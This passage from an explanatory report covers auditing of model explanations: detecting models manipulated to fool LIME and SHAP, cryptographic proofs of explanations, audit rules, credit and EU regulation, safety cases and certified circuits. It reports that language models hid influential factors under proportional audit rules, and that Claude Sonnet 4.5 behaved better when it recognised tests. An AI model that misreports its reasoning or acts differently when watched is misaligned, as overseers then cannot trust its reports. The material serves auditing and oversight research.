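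Applicants who pool their explanations but know nothing else have almost no chance of proving anything. An exception is when the company claims to use a simple model, such as a linear one. In a linear model, gender pushes the score in the same direction for everyone. If the explanations show that being male would have helped low earners and being female would have helped high earners, at least some of them can't have come from a linear model.

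Hinns and colleagues recommend rules that leave the company fewer choices. It should declare its random seeds beforehand, or average over a fixed set of them, and state its computing budget as a number of model evaluations, because the effect of a time limit depends on the hardware. They also want each industry to agree on standard methods and criteria. In the loan example, an auditor with access to the model could more simply run it once more with the applicant's gender changed, which would reveal what the bank left out.

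### Detecting a model that treats explainers differently

LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person. Carmichael and Scheirer built a detector that checks whether the model's decisions on those records fit its decisions on real ones. The auditor needs a set of real records and the model's yes-or-no decisions, but no access to its internals. The detector works as follows:

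1. Run the model on some of the real records and store its decisions.
2. For any other record, find its nearest neighbours among the stored ones. Measure how far away the neighbours with the same decision are, and how far away those with the opposite decision are.
3. Calculate the score

$$\frac{d_{\text{opposite}}}{d_{\text{opposite}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

4. Compare the scores of real records held back for the test with the scores of the explainer's artificial records.

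If the neighbours with the same decision are at distance 1 and those with the opposite decision are at distance 3, the score is 0.75. A low score means the record is closer to records with the opposite decision than to those with the same one. The detector flags the model if the artificial records score much lower than the real ones. The table shows this gap for honest and manipulated models.

| Dataset | LIME, honest | LIME, manipulated | SHAP, honest | SHAP, manipulated |
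|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every manipulated model and raises no false alarms. With LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 work, because the honest reoffending model scores almost as high as the manipulated crime model. An auditor using LIME who had chosen 0.10 beforehand would have accused an honest company. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the difference to LIME's less realistic artificial records, on which even an honest model's decisions can look odd.

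The auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial records with suspicious decisions and generating new ones until there are enough. On the reoffending data, a measure of how well LIME's ranking matched the features the model used was 0.31 without manipulation. Manipulation lowered it to as little as 0.10, and the repair brought it back to about 0.31.

These results are encouraging, but they cover three datasets, simple rule-based models and one known type of manipulation. A company that knows about the detector may find a way around it. There is also no manipulation to detect if the company deploys the more convenient of two ordinary models.

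### Background data and seeds the company can't choose

The auditor can supply the background data instead of letting the company choose it. This doesn't settle which comparison is right, so the auditor should also write down which records it chose and why before seeing any attributions. Otherwise the company can fairly suspect the auditor of picking the records that make the company look worst.

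The random seed needs similar protection, because a company that chooses it can rerun a sampled explanation until it gets a result it likes. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which neither side can choose the seed. The company first commits to its model and a secret random number, using a short string that binds it to both without revealing them. The customer then sends the record to be explained and another random number. The sum of the two numbers determines which samples the explanation uses.

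The order of these steps is important because a company that knew the seed before finalizing its model could keep adjusting the model until the explanations for that seed looked good. An auditor who runs the explainer can get the same protection without cryptography by drawing the seed after the company has handed over the model.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Companies often refuse to hand over their models, so a customer can't tell whether an explanation came from the model that made the decision. Checking explanations from outside can require far more records than anyone has. ExpProof addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that a computation on secret data was correct without revealing anything else about the data. The customer gets a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the explanation came from the model the company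 committed to, with the agreed settings.

Proving that a computation was done correctly usually takes much more work than running it. Yadav and colleagues save some of that work by proving only that LIME's reported coefficients fit almost as well as the best possible ones. This is much easier than repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting linear model inside the proof.

For neural networks with two layers of 16 units and 300 altered copies of each input, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, so an applicant could check it on a phone. A variant that first moves to the nearest point with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. It is useful for applicants far from the borderline, because otherwise all their altered copies may get the same decision, which leaves the explanation empty.

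Those networks are tiny. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), current systems can prove one run of a standard image-recognition network in tens of seconds, but large generative models still require a lot of computation. If one run took 30 seconds to prove, a single explanation that needed 300 runs would take two and a half hours. Such proofs are therefore realistic for a small credit model but not yet for a large language model.

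Yadav and colleagues point out that their proof offers no protection if the company trained the model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions. The proof would still be valid, because the explanation does come from the committed model. A proof of how the company trained the model would help, and cryptographers have built such proofs. But a company could still train several models honestly and commit to the one with the most convenient explanations. The proof also doesn't make LIME more accurate, so if the linear model fits badly, the customer gets a bad explanation with a valid proof.

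The proposal for signed audit records in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) has a similar weakness. A lender publishes a diagram of how the features affect one another and marks which routes from gender to the decision are forbidden. Each decision comes with a signed record tied to that diagram. The audit measures harm as the share of applicants whose decision would change if a change in their gender acted only through the forbidden routes.

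Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on synthetic applicants with built-in discrimination against women. With the correct diagram, the measured harm was 0.430, above their limit of 0.05. When the diagram omitted the direct route from gender to the decision, the measured harm fell to 0.012, the same as for a model without discrimination. The signatures would be valid in both cases. But the model approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women, so anyone could find the gap by counting approvals.

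### Checks that don't depend on the report

Auditors rarely have time to check every feature, so they tend to check the ones ranked highest. This gives the audited party a reason to move a feature down the ranking. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong that incentive is and how to remove it.

In one set-up, a language model answers a question and rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input (each "factor") influenced its answer. For example, the model has to say which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired. The auditor checks a factor by replacing or removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the answer the same, so the true influence of identity is 0. Removing the requirement to be punctual changes the answer, so its true influence is 1.

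Many factors lie somewhere in between. Let *q* be the probability that replacing a factor changes the answer, and *p* the influence that the model reports. The auditor estimates *q* from *n* replacements and penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the report. On average, each check costs the model

$$(p-q)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

The first term is zero for an honest report. The second is the noise in the auditor's estimate, which adds to the penalty even when the model is honest. With *q* = 0.5 and three replacements, the penalty per check is 0.083 for an honest report and 0.333 for a report of zero. The model therefore does better by reporting honestly, as long as the auditor would check the factor whatever the model reports.

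If the auditor distributes checks in proportion to reported influence, the auditor never checks a factor reported as zero. Hiding a factor then carries no penalty and is better for the audited party than reporting it honestly. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a perfectly rational agent on 4,000 cases from four benchmarks, and the agent hid 36.9% of the factors. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks made things worse in a different way, because the agent then exaggerated factors that had no influence.

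When the checks didn't depend on the report at all, the agent reported every factor truthfully. It still reported about 98% of factors truthfully when 10% of the checks were set aside for factors chosen regardless of the report and the rest were distributed as before. The total number of checks stayed the same.

The right share depends on how strong the influences are. Zhang and colleagues derive the smallest share at which complete honesty beats hiding everything. If every factor has the same influence *q*, their formula simplifies to

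$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{1-q}{1-q+nq}$$

With three replacements per check, the minimum share of independent checks is about 4% for *q* = 0.9, 25% for *q* = 0.5 and 75% for *q* = 0.1. The 10% share probably worked so well because most factors in the benchmarks changed the answer either almost always or almost never. An auditor looking for a weak bias should make most of the checks independent of the report or use many more replacements. For *q* = 0.1, a 10% share requires at least 81 replacements per check.

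The formula compares honesty only with hiding everything, so hiding a few factors might still benefit the audited party more than honesty. Zhang and colleagues tested partial distortions numerically and found that honesty worked better than all of them once the share reached 10%.

It is less clear how much today's language models exploit such rules. When given a table with the payoff of each possible report, five commercial models almost always hid factors under the proportional rule and reported truthfully under the independent one. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. Even with no incentive to hide factors, they often understated the influence of identity factors such as race and gender. Checks that don't depend on the report would also catch these errors, intentional or not.

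A company with an illegal bias could lose more by revealing it than a few points for inaccuracy, so the penalty for hiding it has to be larger. Suppose there are five factors, the auditor can check two per case, and 10% of the checks are chosen independently of the report. The auditor then checks a factor reported as zero in 4% of cases. Even if checks never fail, deterring the company in a single case would take a penalty more than 25 times what it gains by hiding the factor. Over 100 cases, there is a 98% chance that the auditor checks the hidden factor at least once.

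## What regulators and safety cases ask of explanations now

Penalties and independent checks deter a company only if somebody can impose them. Regulators in the US, Canada and the European Union already ask companies to explain certain automated decisions, or to understand the models behind them. None of the rules described below sets a limit on an explanation's error. They call for accurate reasons, meaningful explanations or appropriately explainable models, and mostly let the company decide how good an approximation has to be.

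### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders have to tell rejected applicants why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, concluded in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders may not use a model too complex for them to understand if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a footnote, the bureau added that lenders who use explanations computed after the decision, the kind SHAP and LIME produce, "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", and that this might be impossible for some models. It didn't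 specify how to test accuracy or how much error is acceptable.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on the sample forms for refusals (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day and described the step as not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

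The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal. One of them means that since 21 July 2026 the regulation no longer supports claims of disparate impact, where a rule looks neutral but harms one group more than another. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to pay for an audit that looks for proxies such as postcode.

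The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official interpretation of the notice rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, which amounts to a ban on false negatives among the main reasons. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

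The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

| | Savings | Credit history | Length of residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 | 10 |
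| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 60 | 20 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in savings (20 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but in credit history (30 points) when compared with all applicants. On a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are exact Shapley values with the sign reversed. Regulation B therefore accepts two different sets of background data, even though the choice between them can change the main reason.

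A lender can also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results, but the bureau does not define that phrase. The standard is hard to apply to a model whose features interact. In the toy credit model, for example, savings count only if the bank has verified them, so they have no separate point value to compare with an average.

Some instability is harmless under this rule. If two of the four reasons in a letter swap places, the applicant still learns the same four. A rerun that changes which features make the list is more serious, and in Hwang and colleagues' tests, reruns often changed which features were in the top three.

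Lenders have 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant, so they can't easily blame a lack of computing time. At the speed Hwang and colleagues reported, one graphics processor could explain 9,000 refusals in about 17 days, even with 1,600 background records for each.

Lenders can also explain something other than their decision. If an applicant passes the automated scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. Even exact Shapley values for the scoring model would be irrelevant. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The CFPB warns that these factors don't count as the reasons for the lender's decision.

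### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors care about explanations because a bank that doesn't understand its models can lose money. From 2011 the main US guidance on this risk was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a 2021 letter on the same subject.

Explanations are optional under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Banks should check whether a model's design is sound. For some models that means studying the underlying theory, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Regulators also expect banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and act when the differences exceed the bank's own thresholds. They don't suggest a threshold for how large an explanation's error can be.

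The guidance isn't binding either. A bank won't face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so it applies to a boosted-tree credit model but not to a language model that reads loan applications. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC wrote there that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

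The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that regulators used to call artificial intelligence, but it applies the framework mainly to generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider explainability when it rates the risk of a use, along with other factors such as autonomy and whether a decision is reversible.

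This framework sets no enforceable standards. It reminds examiners that existing law still applies and that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. A bank that uses a language model to refuse loans must still give applicants accurate reasons, but no regulator has specified how accurate an approximation of those reasons must be.

Canada's rules are broader. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative systems. OSFI added more on explainability after companies asked for it.

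Under the guideline, each institution sets its own explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers, and on other regulations. People independent of the model's developers then confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable". The institution can still approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the decision.

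An institution could use this process to set a numerical limit, such as requiring two runs of the explainer to agree on the top four features for 95% of refused applicants. OSFI doesn't ask for such a limit, and a reviewer could instead rely on the much weaker check of whether an expert finds the explanation sensible.

The Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute advises supervisors around the world. In its paper *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues warn that techniques such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, and that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that supervisors could accept complex models that are harder to explain if the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they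 suggest restricting where banks can use complex AI or limiting how far it can lower the requirement.

This is a reasonable answer for a bank's own losses, because the bank can check the model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. It doesn't help a rejected applicant, because a model can predict defaults well overall and still refuse someone for a reason the lender has misidentified.

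### Meaningful explanations in European law

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for companies that use high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, and for the people those systems affect. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe any features that help explain its output. The accuracy figure is for the system's predictions, so a provider could report that a hiring model is 94% accurate without giving any figure for its explanations.

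Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system. People have a right to an explanation if such a decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that made the decision must give a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention attributions or set out how to decide which elements are the main ones.

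An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so lawyers can argue about whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

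The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already gives people a related right. Those subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

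The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The company can't answer the court's question with a Shapley value, but it can by running the model once more on the changed data. This requires no approximation, although the company can still cherry-pick which changes to report.

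The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An official can therefore see the model even if the applicant never does. Without this kind of access, a check based only on past decisions can require far more records than exist.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

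No law described so far specifies how the developer of a frontier model must explain the model's internal workings. Such explanations are more likely to appear in a safety case, where the developer chooses the evidence and has to argue that it is strong enough.

Many safety cases use a structure called claims, arguments and evidence. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not sabotage the code it reviews", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence. The developer also gives arguments for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and why each piece of evidence supports its claim. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a particular step instead of the whole document.

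Not every safety case needs explanations. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to argue that an AI system is safe: it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. Capability tests can support the claim that a model is incapable. Evidence about a model's internal reasoning is most useful for arguing that a capable model is trustworthy, because such a model might behave well only during testing.

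Suppose a developer supports the claim about sabotage with two smaller claims:

1. The model did not sabotage any code in the tests.
2. The model did not behave better in the tests because it recognised them as tests.

The test results are evidence for the first claim. For the second, the developer searches the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised the tests, and finds none. This result supports the claim only if the search would have found such signs had they existed. A false negative means that this assumption is wrong, though the rest of the case may still look sound.

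As with the audits of planted behaviours, a reviewer can't judge how much a clean result is worth unless the developer also reports how often the search misses what it is looking for.

A safety case with an objective as strict as the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch can't rely on one internal search alone. It also needs safeguards that would still work if the search missed something, and the developer has to show that they wouldn't fail for the same reason as the search.

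### How developers have used interpretability

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) includes an early outline of a hypothetical safety case that uses interpretability to argue that a model isn't hiding its intentions. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety framework for models with more dangerous capabilities. The outline explains what researchers would have to establish for the argument to work, but doesn't claim that they have done so.

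Anthropic used interpretability in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in the model's system card in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have been behaving well for that reason. Researchers looked for internal patterns linked to recognising artificial situations and suppressed them during the tests. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave more often, so the ordinary results had partly depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

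This is stronger evidence than a list of attributions, because the researchers changed the model and measured how it behaved. They also compared these changes with random ones, which helps rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect. But the results only give rates of misbehaviour with and without each change, not the chance that the model recognised a test through some other pattern the researchers missed.

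Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 comes closer to a complete safety case. It combines evidence about the model's behaviour with arguments about the safeguards around it, and concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

Stating a conclusion in words is more honest than inventing a number, but it makes weak evidence hard to spot. Readers can't tell how much the risk would rise if one method missed half of what it was meant to find.

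Reviewers could ask for the miss rate on planted faults. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the success of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the test models, so a rate measured on one set of planted faults might not apply to the deployed model at all.

### Who gets to look inside

An outside reviewer needs enough access to the system to measure errors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them read the model's weights and internal activity, compute gradients and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

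The access an auditor needs depends on the evidence.

| Evidence | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Checking the company's explanations against past decisions | Records, decisions and explanations |
| SHAP, LIME and pairs of inputs that differ in one feature | Running the model on chosen inputs |
| Attribution patching | Internal activity and gradients |
| Activation patching | Reading and changing internal activity |
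| Influence functions | Gradients and training examples |
| Retraining without an example | Training data, code and enough computing power |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that tests from outside a model can miss failures that auditors could find with access to its internals. For example, gradients help an auditor search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, which otherwise takes trial and error. Retraining can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. The paper also points out that explanations based only on inputs and outputs can be unreliable.

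Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights could be worth a great deal, and training data and code are trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that prevents them from downloading the weights, or let them work on site in a secure room, with legal duties of confidentiality.

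The harder objection is that more access may not lead to better verdicts. The best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits didn't use the model's internals, which weakens any claim that internal access is enough for a good audit but doesn't show that auditors can do without it. If a developer supports its safety case with attribution patching, a reviewer has to run activation patching on some of the same components to measure the errors, which requires internal access.

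Auditors of frontier models in the US mostly depend on what the developer agrees to. Congress could change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law as of early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

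The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access, since it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator on site could watch how a developer produces its explanations and ask about results left out of the safety case. But being on site doesn't by itself include permission to change the model's internal activity, and without that permission an evaluator would still have to rely on the developer's claims about the accuracy of its fast estimates.

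## Which error guarantees can be demanded, and what they cost

An auditor who doesn't want to take a developer's word for an explanation's accuracy can demand an error guarantee. The weakest guarantees only limit how far another run might differ from earlier runs. The strongest are mathematical proofs that cover every input in a region, but so far researchers have produced these only for circuits in networks with fewer than a hundred components.

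### From reruns to rankings

The spread of several reruns comes with a weak guarantee. If *k* runs are independent and use the same settings, the chance that one more run falls outside their range is at most 2/(*k* + 1). For five runs, as in Hwang and colleagues' tests, that bound is one in three. An auditor who wants to lower it to 5% needs 39 runs. The guarantee holds for any explainer and any model, however large, but it only covers the result of another run and can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as the one from K-means backgrounds.

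A confidence interval limits the distance to the exact value instead. For a Shapley value estimated from *m* orderings, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi_i\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of the feature's contributions across the orderings. The orderings have to be random and independent, and there must be enough of them to include any rare effects. Hoeffding's bound drops the second condition but needs more orderings.

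Sometimes the auditor cares more about which features make the list than about their exact values. Suppose a refusal letter gives four reasons out of 20 features, and each of the true top four leads each of the other 16 by at least *g*, on a score from 0 to 1. Sampling could put any of 64 pairs in the wrong order. Adding up the bounds for all the pairs shows that the right four make the list with probability 1 − δ after

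$$m\ge\frac{8}{g^2}\ln\frac{64}{\delta}$$

orderings. For a gap of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 22,900 orderings or 435,000 coalition evaluations, less than half of what exact values take. For a gap of 0.01, computing the exact values takes less work than sampling.

The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so a ranking guarantee has to let the explainer leave near-ties unresolved.

### Circuits that survive a change of prompts

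Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply the same idea to circuits, which can change when a researcher swaps a few prompts. Their method works with any algorithm that finds circuits from a set of examples:

1. Delete each example with probability *p*.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
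4. Certify a component as "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and as "out" if it is missing from more than τ of them. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the final circuit.

Step 4 allows for sampling error, so that all the decisions hold together with 99.9% confidence. They remain valid if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

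examples. The reason is that changing *r* examples makes no difference to a run that deletes all *r* of them, which happens with probability *p<sup>r</sup>*. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p<sup>r</sup>*. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as *p<sup>r</sup>* is at least 1.5 − τ.

This argument is slightly weaker than the theorem that Anani and colleagues state. It shows that a certified component keeps more than half of the votes, but not that its share stays above τ. If the share fell from 96% to 60%, a new run of the method would abstain, and the component would drop out of the circuit.

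For image networks they used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which protects against changing one image out of 50. For language tasks they raised *p* to as much as 0.99, which protects against changing up to 59 prompts. But each task had only 100 prompts, so the average run had a single prompt left.

The largest set of components tested was the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small. Certification also made the circuits smaller. On a year-completion task, the certified circuit had about 1% of the edges instead of 4% and was just as accurate. The extra computation can be small. For an image network, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a single run, because the software stored each image's scores and reused them. Without this reuse, certification took about 1,000 times as long as a single run.

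On images, the certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network on the same images. On a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the network 7%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100%. The higher accuracy also isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, and an auditor needs a circuit that does so to learn why the network makes them.

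The guarantee covers stability, so a consistent mistake can still be certified. If the search algorithm relies on slopes, and an important component has a slope near zero on every prompt, the method will certify with 99.9% confidence that the component is outside the circuit. Anani and colleagues warn that people could misread certified explanations as complete accounts of a model.

### How often a simple explanation is wrong

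A short rule with a known failure rate may be more useful to a loan applicant than a list of attributions. In an example from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), a rule that always holds might need six conditions to explain why an applicant was approved. A shorter rule with only two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income, might hold for 98% of similar applicants.

Koriche and colleagues extend such rules to weighted sums of at most *k* yes-or-no features. The sum must equal the model's output exactly for the applicant. They define random neighbours of the applicant by flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>σ</sup>). For a yes-or-no model, the error *R* is the chance that a neighbour with the same weighted sum gets a different decision.

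Finding the rule with the smallest *R* is out of reach for large neural networks. It combines a search over sets of features with a count of outcomes for each set, and Koriche and colleagues prove that it is as hard as any problem of this kind. They therefore bound *R* using a quantity that is easy to measure. Scale the model's outputs to lie between −1 and 1, and let *F* be a quarter of the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output on *m* random neighbours. With probability 1 − δ,

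$$R\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,(F+\varepsilon)\quad\text{if}\quad m\ge\frac{(k+1)^4}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(16\ln(2d)+\ln\frac2\delta\right)$$

provided that no weight is larger than 1. For five features out of 100, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes about 2.9 million samples. The result is still weak. With σ = 2, about one feature in eight flips and the factor in front is 1.9, so even a perfect fit only guarantees that the rule fails for at most 19% of such neighbours. Lowering that to 5% would take about 41 million samples.

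The bound needs so many samples because it covers every possible rule at once, which means it holds even if the company picks its rule after seeing the samples. An auditor who receives one finished rule can test it on fresh neighbours that satisfy the rule. If all 59 neighbours in such a test get the same decision as the applicant, the rule's failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

Koriche and colleagues tested their methods on small neural networks for 16 tabular datasets with up to 1,652 yes-or-no features. They found that far fewer samples than the bound requires were enough in practice. However, they split most numeric features into four ranges and made each range a separate yes-or-no feature. Flipping these independently produces applicants whose income falls into two ranges at once, or into none. The guarantee therefore covers the model's behaviour on many impossible applicants,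 which is a specification error if the auditor cares about real ones.

For images, an explanation may use concepts such as wheels instead of individual pixels. Typically, a program compresses a network's internal activity into a few concepts and then reconstructs the activity from them. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, bound the damage that this compression does to the output:

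$$\text{output error}\le L\times\text{reconstruction error}$$

Here *L* is the most that the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activity. If the reconstruction and the rest of the network are both linear, the sum of the concepts' contributions and a baseline exactly equals the output from the reconstructed activity. The same bound then limits the difference between this sum and the real output.

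On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the bound was about four to ten times larger than the actual error. For non-linear reconstructions, the corresponding bound was 100 to 1,000 times too large. If an auditor can run the network on the reconstructed activity, measuring the error directly is more accurate than relying on the bound.

The bound also limits only the root mean square error over many images. If the output is exactly right for 99% of images and off by 1 for the rest, that error is 0.1, which would look acceptable to an auditor who never saw the failures. A small error also doesn't show that the explanation credits the right concepts. If wheels and roads always appear together, the explanation can divide the credit between them in any way without changing the total.

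### Proofs over a whole region

However many inputs an auditor samples, the explanation could fail on one in between. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out with a verifier, a program that computes limits which a network's output can't exceed for any input in a region. Their algorithm finds circuits that satisfy

$$|f_C(z)-f(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

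where *f* is the full network's output and *f<sub>C</sub>* is the output when everything outside the circuit *C* stays at a fixed value, such as zero. The region *Z* contains every image that differs from one of a few examples by at most ε in each pixel.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. The algorithm starts with the full network and tries removing each component in turn, making the removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

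They compared this with the usual approach, which checks the inequality only on the example images. They then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits satisfied the inequality across the whole region.

| Task | Components in the network | Usual circuit: size | Usual circuits that held across the region | Proved circuit: size | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
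| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The usual circuits took less than a second each to find, but most failed on some input close to the images they had worked on. The proved circuits all hold across the region around those images by construction, and they have only a few more components.

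The tolerance δ was generous, though, at 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs, measured on the network's raw score for the correct class. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a difference of 2 changes the odds of that class by a factor of 7.4, and a difference of 5 changes them by a factor of 148, so a proved circuit can still give a different answer from the network.

The low figures for the usual circuits also depend on the criterion. When Hadad and colleagues instead required digit circuits to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the usual circuits passed.

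A larger region makes the proof more meaningful but the explanation less useful. When the region's size, ε, was raised from 0.01 to 0.05 for digits, the average circuit proved faithful grew to 29 of the network's 31 neurons, making it hardly simpler than the network itself.

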